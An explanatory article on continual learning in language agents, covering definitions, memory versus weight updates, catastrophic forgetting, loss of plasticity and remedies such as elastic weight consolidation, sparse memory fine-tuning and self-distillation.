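# Continual and self-initiated learning in language agents, and its safety

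## What counts as an agent that keeps learning

Continual learning is learning that continues after an AI system has started doing real work for its users. Most language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do little of it. Their developers stop training them before release, and conversations with users don't change them afterwards. Researchers in universities and AI companies want to change that. Some also want self-initiated learning, in which the agent itself decides whether, what, when and how to learn. Such an agent could get better at a job with experience, as people do. It would also undermine the assumption behind most safety testing that the system in use is the same as the one tested.

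### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next token with the actual one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After an enormous number of these steps, the developer trains the model further on narrower material, using fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts receive scores as rewards, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

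Then the developer freezes the weights, tests the frozen model and releases it. The tests include benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that testing before release assumes every copy of the released model responds to a given input with the same probabilities, whoever the user is and however long ago the release was. If that holds, a test result from before the release also applies to the copy a customer uses a year later.

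A model with frozen weights can still respond to earlier events in a session. The user's messages, the model's replies and any files it has opened are all in the context window, the text a model can read at one time. Anthropic's documentation lists windows of 200,000 and one million tokens for its Claude models. A user who mentions a nut allergy at the start of a session can expect nut-free recipes ten messages later without any change to the model's weights, but the window empties when the session ends.

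A language agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions over many steps. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, sends it a task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the context window. The model then writes the next command. What an agent learns can be stored in the model's weights, the context window, files outside the model, the scaffold's code, or the tools.

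### A yes-or-no question and three matters of degree

An agent is a continual learner if updates during deployment (the period in which it does real work for users) persist and change what it does later. Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no question, but how well it learns is a matter of degree, which we can judge by looking at three things.

Agents that keep learning differ in how constantly they update, how efficiently they learn, and how little they forget. An agent that revises its notes after every task updates more constantly than one updated by a monthly batch job. Efficiency is how much useful knowledge or skill the agent extracts from a given amount of experience. A cook who burns one pan of garlic turns the heat down the next day, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands of attempts to learn a comparable lesson. Forgetting means that a new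 update overwrites something an existing ability depended on, which is different from a lesson failing to persist. Clearing the context window returns the agent to where it was before the session, with all the abilities it had then, while a bad weight update can break an ability that had worked for years.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead defines continual learning as increasing competence as the world changes. It separates cases where an agent meets a new domain from cases where its task stays the same but the world changes. In the second group, company finances may drift from one year's filings to the next, a single fact may change (as when Wikipedia editors revise an entry), or the agent's own earlier actions inside a web application may alter what it faces at the next step. This definition describes well what people want from such agents, but it excludes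 an agent whose updates make it worse. An agent that has stored a false lesson, or has become readier to help with something harmful, has departed from its tested version just as much as one that has improved, and safety work needs to track that departure in either case.

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) adopt Abel and colleagues' 2023 definition, under which a reinforcement learning problem is continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Checkers is not a continual problem, because a program has provably solved it and could not raise its win rate by learning more. They argue that most real settings are continual problems, because the world is too complex for any agent to contain the best fixed way of behaving in it. Their definition identifies problems where continual learning would help, and is broadly compatible with the one used here, which identifies the agents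 that are doing it.

None of these definitions requires the weights to change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares different ways of updating an agent between stages of work: rewriting the instructions, writing to an external memory, attaching a small add-on to the network, or altering the weights.

### Four levels, from frozen to self-altering

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by the part that experience changes.

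| Level | What changes with experience | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last |
| In-context | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| Storage-based | Files or databases outside the model | Until someone or something edits or deletes them |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the structure of the agent itself | Until a later update alters them again |

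Their notation makes the differences exact. A turn is one exchange between the system and its surroundings, and a session is all the turns that share a context window. The system's internal state after turn t of session s is z(s,t), which consists of everything carried over from the past that can affect the next output, such as earlier messages, stored memories and the weights. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from a probability distribution that depends only on x and z(s,t). After each turn, an update rule computes the next state from the input, the output and any feedback.

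For a frozen system, z(s,t) equals z(0,0), the state at release, for every s and t. Its answers to the same question on the first day and the hundredth may differ because it samples at random, but the probability of each answer is the same. An in-context learner's state changes as t grows and returns to its starting value when a new session begins. A storage-based learner keeps part of its state from one session to the next, but its weights don't change. In a parameter-based learner, the weights change too.

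Suppose a coding agent works on a project whose tests fail unless a certain database is running. With only in-context learning, the agent works this out at turn 12 and starts the database unprompted at turn 30, but runs into the same failure in the next session. With storage, it writes a line about the database to a file and reads it when the next session opens. With parameter-based learning, training on the record of the failed session adjusts the agent's weights, so it tends to check for the database without needing a note. It may also begin to check for databases in projects that have none. Lessons in weights can spread in unintended ways like this, which is one reason the choice between notes and weights matters.

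A single agent can use all of these levels. Storage and weight changes can also be specific to one user or shared by all users. If each user's copy keeps its own memory, copies that were identical at release diverge as they work with different people on different tasks.

### Hard cases

Many companies give a language model a searchable index of their manuals. For every question, the program fetches the relevant passages and pastes them into the context window, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Pacchiardi and colleagues list it under storage-based learning, but that fits only when the system writes to the index. If the index stays as it was at release, the system does not count as one that keeps learning, because its experience changes nothing in the index. Nor does a model that searches the live web count merely because its answers are different next month, since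 only the web has changed. An agent does count once it files its own past work in the index and retrieves it later.

A notes file that a coding agent writes for itself is a clearer case. Claude Code starts each session with an empty context window, and Anthropic describes two mechanisms that carry knowledge between sessions. One is a file of instructions that the user writes. The other, called auto memory, is a set of notes that Claude writes about the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, project deadlines and decisions, and where to find things outside the project. Claude records what seems worth keeping and skips what it could work out again from the code. The scaffold loads an index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at the start of every conversation, and the notes stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them. They guide the model without binding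 it, and Anthropic's documentation says Claude treats them as context, "not enforced configuration". The notes are persistent updates from experience during deployment, so the agent is a continual learner, though a modest one. The file that the user writes is a more doubtful case because a person has done the learning and the agent only reads the result. The case where a user says "remember that" after the agent finally gets something right falls somewhere in between.

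Learning within a single session counts for as long as the session lasts, and counts for more the longer that is, because lessons need to persist only as long as the work does. If a context window could hold an entire three-month project, lessons from the first week would still be there in the last, and losing them afterwards might do little harm. Behdin and colleagues accept that learning inside the context window can in principle be a form of continual learning, but they leave open whether a finite window gives an agent enough to explore, or to work out which of its earlier actions led to a good result.

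Fine-tuning that a user orders fails the test, even though it changes the weights permanently. If a hospital pays to have a released model trained on its discharge letters, it gets a second frozen model. The hospital deliberately had the model trained once and can evaluate the result before using it. After that, the new model learns nothing from its work. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such jobs for roughly this reason, saying that they lack continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience.

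They exclude new versions from the developer as well. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom considers a hypothetical in which Anthropic collects records of successful Claude Code sessions and uses them to train a new version of the model each month. This might produce very strong coding agents, but the model in use during a given month would learn nothing from that month's sessions, and each new version would be tested before anyone used it.

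Excluding periodic retraining gets harder to defend as the interval between updates shrinks. Cursor Tab, a product that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers train it on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Behdin and colleagues report that a full cycle of release, data collection and update takes between one and a half and two hours, and they present the product as an example of continual learning. They also allow that periodic retraining can qualify if the agent, rather than a human operator, triggers it. Who triggers the retraining seems less important here than how much testing the interval allows. A month is long enough to test a new version thoroughly, but two hours allows little beyond automatic checks. By that standard, Cursor Tab counts as a continual learner and a model updated monthly does not, though there is no sharp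 line between them.

Finally, the definition cannot require perfect retention, because people forget constantly and are still the standard example of continual learners. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of its writer, who passed calculus twelve years ago and expects to fail it today. Forgetting makes a learner less effective, but the learner still meets the definition.

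### Why people want agents that learn on the job

The most general argument is that the world keeps changing after the training data is collected. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe two problems that a bigger training set cannot solve: real-life data always contains rare cases the system has never met, and it keeps changing. The usual remedy is more fine-tuning, which needs experts to gather the data, choose the method and check the result. They say AI systems have "outsourced" learning to people. An animal, by contrast, learns from what it finds in a new environment.

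Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of change after release. The first is the agent's own actions, as when a video recommender gradually alters what its users like. The second is outside change, such as seasons, markets and worn joints in a robot arm. The third is a shift in goals when regulators or owners change what they ask for. The fourth is situations that no finite training period could have included. They call a deployment "measurable" if a trustworthy signal of success, such as completed rides or accepted suggestions, keeps arriving after release. They argue, only for these deployments, that a system that doesn't use the signal performs worse than it could.

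They support this with two commercial systems. An updated Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, an algorithm that kept learning from the results of its matches between drivers and riders let drivers complete millions more rides a year and added over $30 million in annual revenue. Lyft's engineers had first measured its effect by alternating it with other policies in live use. Both results are good evidence that learning after release can be practical, but they are weaker evidence about language agents. Cursor Tab gets quick feedback on each suggestion, Lyft's system is not a language model, and the Cursor figures do not separate the benefit of updating every two hours from the benefit of training on user reactions.

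For language agents, the argument is based more on how people become good at their jobs. A new employee doesn't know which tests are flaky, whose approval a change needs, or what the team tried last year and abandoned. Hardly any of this is in a model's training data, and nobody has written much of it down. Transformer counts the ability to learn incrementally as a large part of what makes human workers valuable. Research is an extreme case. Scientists learn which experiments are worth running by running many, most of which disappoint, and an agent that keeps nothing from its first thousand experiments is no better at choosing the next one. Not everyone thinks the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling of existing systems to yield something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,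 who thinks models would transform the world even without continual learning.

### Do deployed models learn "essentially nothing"?

ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, seems to contradict the claim by Dupoux and colleagues that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), ChatGPT gained a memory in April 2024, at first as a list of facts that it saved mostly when a user told it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past conversations and selects what to remember. The 2026 version also revises old entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went.

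The claim holds for the weights of the large chat models, but "essentially nothing" is too strong for whole systems, which can include stored notes. Transformer notes that telling a model it did well in a chat does not change its weights. It also denies that stored notes are learning, and compares the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. The comparison is right that a note helps only if the reader already has the ability to use it. But Leonard's tattoos change what he does next, sometimes drastically, and anyone trying to predict his behaviour would want to read them.

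Dupoux and colleagues have in mind something more demanding than memory. They acknowledge that users adapt models through prompts and fine-tuning, and that newer methods let a model adjust while it runs, but they call the latter "minor variations" on a rigid system compared with a child acquiring a whole language. They find that models lack three abilities that occur across the animal kingdom: choosing their own training data, switching between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Auto memory and dreaming do a little of the first, since both select what to keep. But engineers designed the selection process, and they would have to hand over far more of it to a controller, which Dupoux and colleagues call System M, before the learning was the agent's own.

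## Forgetting and loss of the ability to learn

A weight update that teaches an agent one company's conventions may make it worse at chemistry or French, whoever directs the learning. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A less familiar problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for long enough gets worse at learning anything new. A network can have either problem without the other, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

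### Why an update damages other abilities

Training on a new task can make even a model with two weights forget an old one. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for inputs x₁ and x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A is to answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), and task B is to answer 0 when the input is (1, 1). Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. Task A has x₂ = 0, so training on A changes only w₁, and the weights end at (1, 0). The model now answers 1 on task B, where it should answer 0. Both of B's inputs are 1, so training on B lowers the two weights equally until they sum to 0, at (0.5, −0.5). The model then gets B right, but its answer on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

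The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model did not forget A for lack of capacity. Any pair that sums to 0 solves B, and gradient descent stopped at the nearest such pair because B's data contains no information about what A needed. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that joint solutions should be easier to find in large networks. Many different settings of the weights perform equally well, so there is probably a solution to B close to the existing solution to A. The difficulty is getting training to reach that solution.

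Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced two measures of how tasks affect each other. Let R(i, j) be the score on task j after training on tasks 1 to i, let T be the number of tasks, and let b(j) be an untrained model's score on task j.

Backward transfer = 1/(T−1) × the sum, over tasks j = 1 to T−1, of R(T, j) − R(j, j)

Forward transfer = 1/(T−1) × the sum, over tasks j = 2 to T, of R(j−1, j) − b(j)

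Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and it is negative when the model forgets. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a task the model hasn't trained on yet. If we score the two-weight model as 1 minus the size of its error, its backward transfer is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because training on B lowered its score on A from 1 to 0.5. Its forward transfer is 0 − 1 = −1, because the untrained model happened to answer B correctly and training on A lowered its score on B to 0.

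Papers define these measures differently, so their numbers are not always comparable. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign of backward transfer, so that lower is better. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) computes forward transfer by comparing the model's score on a task after training on it with the score of a separate model trained on that task alone. By that definition, the two-weight model's forward transfer is 0, since it learns B perfectly with or without earlier training.

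The harder problem for a large language model is that nobody can list the tasks it has already learned. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report on an October 2025 seminar of continual learning researchers. The participants concluded that testing a large model thoroughly after every update costs too much, sometimes more than the update itself, and that existing benchmarks cover only a sparse sample of what such a model can do. A model that shows a small drop on these benchmarks may therefore have a larger one on tasks they don't cover.

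### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy is to keep mixing examples of old tasks into the new training. In the two-weight model, another round on A moves the weights from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5), and another round on B moves them to (0.75, −0.75), where the answer on A is 0.75. Each further pair of rounds halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, −1).

Replay works well when the old data is available. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought it impractical for long sequences of tasks, since the stored data grows with the number of tasks. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that a modern language model has been through many stages of training, and a replay mixture would have to preserve the results of all of them. They don't run a replay experiment. Kanan took nearly the opposite view at the seminar, arguing that storage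 is cheap and data is abundant, while computing power is scarce. That favours replaying a well-chosen sample. In the seminar report, Tuytelaars describes experiments in which the examples a network learned most slowly were the first it forgot, and choosing replay examples by how quickly the network learned them reduced forgetting.

### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, needs no old data while the new task is being learned. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss (the error that training tries to reduce):

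L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after training on A. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which approximates how sharply the loss on A rises as that weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls hardest on the weights A depends on most.

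In the two-weight model with squared error, Fᵢ is the square of the weight's input on task A, so F = (1, 0). The total loss is ½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)². Both terms are 0 only at (1, −1), so training reaches the joint solution for any positive λ. A penalty that protects both weights equally does much worse. With λ = 1, training ends at (2/3, −1/3), where the model outputs 2/3 on A instead of 1, and 1/3 on B instead of 0.

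But the order of the tasks matters. Suppose the model learns B first. Its starting weights of (0, 0) already solve B, and B uses both inputs, so F = (1, 1). Training on A with λ = 1 then ends at (0.5, 0), which gives 0.5 on both tasks. B depends only on the sum of the weights, but elastic weight consolidation scores each weight separately, so it penalizes the useful change of raising one weight while lowering the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted this approximation because computing how every pair of weights interacts is infeasible in a large network.

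The early evidence came from images and games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A uniform penalty prevented it from learning later ones properly, but with elastic weight consolidation it retained the earlier tasks and learned the later ones. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, counting human-level play on one game as 1 point. Without elastic weight consolidation the total stayed below 1, while agents with it learned to play several games. In a replication that reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) again found much less forgetting on digit tasks, but slightly slower new learning.

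### Updating few weights

A more drastic version of the same idea freezes most weights. If w₁ stays fixed while the two-weight model trains on B, only w₂ can change, and it goes straight to −1. This works because A doesn't use w₂. In an ordinary language model, it's hard to find weights that are needed only for a new lesson.

Lin and colleagues therefore used a model with a memory layer, a large table of trainable entries of which the model consults only a few at a time. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters, and a table of one million slots replaced part of one of its 22 layers. For each token, each of four lookup mechanisms reads 32 slots. Sparse memory fine-tuning counts which slots a batch of new text uses and gives each slot a score:

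score = (the slot's share of all lookups in the batch) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. A slot scores highly if the model uses it heavily on the new lesson and rarely on general text. Training then changes only the top-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment). Updating 25 slots was enough to teach the model one fact, that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* is called Vienna.

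In that experiment the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then measured its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. The score dropped 89% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and 71% after LoRA, a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights. It dropped 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other methods. Part of the gap came from the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, because each method used the one that suited it best. But sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when every method used the same optimiser.

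Lin and colleagues built their model with a memory layer from the start. Existing models lack such a layer, and two later papers added one to finished models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports rapid learning of new facts with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged the model's arithmetic reasoning. Gupta, Shah and colleagues had more mixed results in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). They trained a model with half a billion parameters on medical exam questions. Sparse updates raised its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and changed its scores on two tests of general ability by at most about a point. With LoRA and full fine-tuning, the model forgot more but also learned more. A frozen model forgets nothing, so low forgetting is impressive only when the model learns as much as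 it would with other methods. Lin and colleagues' method met that standard for isolated facts, but they did not test it on skills such as coding.

### Training on the model's own outputs

The remaining remedy changes what the model trains on. A language model can usually be right in many ways, unlike the two-weight model, which has only one right answer for each input. Suppose a language model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 70% of the time, "four" 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 10%. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and rewards the correct ones. If it removes the wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, the model ends up at about 78% "4" and 22% "four". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate answers from elsewhere. If those answers all say "four", the model moves towards 100% "four". Both end points are always correct, but the second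 is much further from the original model. KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is about 0.11 for the first and 1.61 for the second.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested whether this difference affects forgetting. They trained a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each training method. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for common sense, factual knowledge, instruction-following and programming. When the two methods reached the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The gap was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp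 losses on the benchmarks.

To find out why, they searched for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and the updated model, measured on the new task alone. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network that they could train to completion, and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse. Even a measure that weighted each change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does, explained only 58% in the small network. The two-weight model shows why distance can be a poor guide, since (1, −1) is further from (1, 0) than (0.5, −0.5) is, yet it preserves task A.

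Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model trains on than on the training algorithm. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions, to separate the effect of using the model's own answers from the effect of penalising wrong ones. The two methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalised wrong ones.

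This result lets a developer estimate forgetting without retesting every old ability, but it is a correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage unrelated skills, and they tested only moderate-sized models. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward, and it can only strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally. For example, a model that has never heard of a particular earthquake will not guess its details often enough to learn them from rewards.

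Self-distillation is meant to give the same benefit using demonstrations instead of rewards. In the method from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes its own answer, and training shifts its probabilities, token by token, towards those the teacher assigns to the same text. The teacher is a good guide because the expert's answer improves its own answers without changing its general behaviour much. On a tool-use test, a seven-billion-parameter model solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when given a demonstration. The KL divergence between the teacher and the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

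The most demanding test trained one model on three skills in sequence: tool use, chemistry questions and medical reasoning. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, but with supervised fine-tuning it began losing each skill as soon as training moved on. In a separate test, the model studied Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions about them fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. The gap was wider, 98% to 80%, on indirect questions such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

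The method takes about four times as much training time as supervised fine-tuning and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context window. A three-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Some loss of old abilities remained. The student also copied odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The method was tested on only three skills, which is few for an agent that is supposed to learn for years.

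The success of self-distillation fits a broader suggestion that learning in the context window can protect learning in the weights. Chan presented tests of one version of this idea in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*. In this version, a model that can infer its task from context may be able to target weight updates to that task more precisely.

### When a network stops being able to learn

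A network can also lose the ability to learn new tasks, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They used photographs in 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. They trained the network on 1,200 images per task and then tested it on 200 new images from the same two categories. They never retested old tasks, so forgetting could not directly lower the score. Accuracy on early tasks reached 88%. By the 2,000th task, the network did about as well as a simple linear model or worse, even though the tasks had not become harder.

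Another of their experiments shows that a network can lose plasticity even when it is kept from forgetting. The network learned to recognise 100 categories of image, five at a time, and kept training on all the earlier categories as new ones arrived (complete replay). By the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a fresh network trained on the same images. A network can also forget without losing plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks whose layers are all linear do not lose plasticity, yet the two-weight model, which is linear, forgets readily.

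Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk by reinforcement learning. With the floor's friction held constant, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. In the failing networks, most units had become almost inactive, and the weights had kept growing. Penalising large weights helped, but several standard techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

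Their remedy, continual backpropagation, recycles units that contribute little. After each ordinary training update, it goes through every hidden layer as follows:

1. It adds 1 to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, a running average of how much the unit influences the next layer. The new utility is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|, where h is the unit's current output and the sum covers its outgoing weights.
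2. It counts the units older than a set age, such as 1,000 updates, multiplies that count by a tiny replacement rate, such as 0.00001, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to 0.
4. It resets that unit's age and utility to 0 and subtracts 1 from the total.

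In a layer of 512 units, these settings replace about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at 0 so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and the minimum age gives it time to become useful before it can be replaced. With this method, the image networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments ran. The walking robot's network also needed a small penalty on large weights.

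Plasticity loss is much milder in language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, which the main training never included, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

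Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to these turning points, T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269, where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks before decline begins. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts that a model with one billion parameters will begin to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly matches earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that models of this size became harder to fine-tune after more than two trillion tokens of ordinary training.

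The decline was small, and differences between languages often obscured it. The formula also comes from models far smaller than the ones companies deploy. Extrapolated to 100 billion parameters, it gives about 80 trillion tokens, but nobody has tested it at that size. Three of the models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching between languages was not the cause. None of the internal changes measured, including inactive units and growing weights, explained the decline across all models.

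They mention continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not try it. Better evidence supports a simpler measure, weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each training step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models gained more from fine-tuning if they had been pretrained with stronger weight decay. Some of these models performed worse before fine-tuning but better after it, so a developer who picks the model with the best scores at the end of pretraining may get one that learns less well afterwards.

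### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a coauthor of the continual backpropagation paper, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that method. He said this in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode about the company the two men founded to build continually learning agents.

The published experiments with that algorithm don't establish this, because they measured plasticity but not forgetting. The algorithm might make forgetting worse in some cases. Its measure of utility mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, so a unit that matters only for a task the agent last did in March may look useless by June and be recycled. Tracking what each unit contributes could also be used to decide which units to protect, and Sutton may have something like that in mind, but that would be a different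 algorithm and would need its own tests.

The other methods give more reason for optimism. Nothing in the mechanism makes forgetting inevitable when one set of weights can handle both the old and new tasks, and both sparse updates and self-distillation greatly reduce forgetting in language models without replaying old data. But the best results come from tests with 1,000 facts or three skills, in models far smaller than the leading ones, and some forgetting remained. Van de Weijer told the 2025 seminar that he had found catastrophic forgetting in image-generating models even after very small updates. The tests of both methods were also short, and an agent that updates its weights every day for years could accumulate losses that those tests would not reveal.

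Preventing all forgetting might not be desirable. Suppose the rule behind task A changes, so that the right answer to (1, 0) is now 0. No pair of weights can satisfy both the old rule and the new one, and the model ought to forget the old one. Elastic weight consolidation with λ = 1 would instead produce an answer of 0.5, which is wrong under either rule. Replaying outdated examples in equal numbers with new ones would do the same. Similarly, if a company lowered its refund limit from $500 to $200, an agent that averaged the two limits would wrongly approve a $350 refund.

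Mundt made a similar argument at the seminar. He used a collection of books spanning 250 years to show that changes in language and society make some knowledge obsolete, and he argued that continual learning methods are poorly suited to revising knowledge because most are designed to add it without losing any. Kanan said that the goal should be to maximise the competence a model retains and its forward transfer, for a given amount of computing, rather than to minimise forgetting. That seems right for an agent with a job to do, provided that someone decides which competences it must retain. An agent can forget an abandoned project's file names, but it must retain its safety training. Backward transfer scores do not distinguish between these losses, and they count a correct revision as forgetting unless someone updates the old test.

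Deliberate forgetting is also difficult, because the unwanted knowledge shares weights with other knowledge. Twardowski reported at the same seminar that removing a single concept from a model can substantially change how it handles other concepts that seem unrelated. An agent that erases the old refund limit from its weights could also lose some of what it knows about the returns policy.

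## Storing lessons in notes or in weights

One reason to keep an agent's lessons in notes rather than in its weights is that deleting an outdated line from a text file leaves the rest of the file intact, while removing a fact from a network's weights can damage other knowledge. But a note takes up room in the context window, and it helps only if the agent finds and understands it.

Whether notes or weights are the better place for a lesson depends on the lesson. As a small example, suppose a coding agent is working on an accounting program whose billing tests keep failing. After an hour it discovers that the migration tests have to run first, because they create the database tables that the billing tests use. The agent could keep this lesson in six places.

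### One lesson in six places

| Place | How the lesson gets in | How it comes back | How to correct it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The agent works out why the tests failed | The model can refer to it at every later step | Add a message that contradicts it | The session ends |
| Written memory | The agent adds a line to a file | The scaffold loads the file, or the agent searches for it | Edit the line | Someone deletes it, or a search misses it |
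| Compressed neural memory | A training run compresses the record of the session | The server loads the result before the model reads its task | Train again on corrected text | Someone deletes it, or the compression drops the detail |
| Scaffold | The agent or an engineer makes the program run the migration tests first | The program does it every time | Change the code | Someone rewrites that part of the program |
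| Tools | The agent writes a test command with the order built in | The model calls the command | Change the command | The model stops using the command |
| Weights | Training makes the right order more likely | The model tends to choose it without looking anything up | Train again, at some risk to other abilities | A later update overwrites it |

Only the change to the scaffold guarantees the right order, because an ordinary program runs the step whatever the model writes. The new test command works only if the model calls it instead of running the tests by hand. An agent can also make a lesson unnecessary, for example by rewriting the billing tests so that they create their own tables. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, groups written memory and reusable skills as parts of the "harness" around a model, and treats changes to the weights separately.

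### How an agent keeps notes

*When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple way to organise written memory. When the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories for every later session, such as "run the migration tests before the billing tests". It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and learned, which can be long. The scaffold puts the memories into the context window at the start of each session and leaves the documentation on disk, where the model can open it when needed.

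The hard part is selecting information that the model has now but a fresh copy would lack. The test order qualifies because the model learned it in this project, while the command for running tests in Python doesn't because every copy learned it in training. Models have often selected badly. The post describes ChatGPT saving irrelevant memories, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 bringing up a stored note about apples in unrelated conversations.

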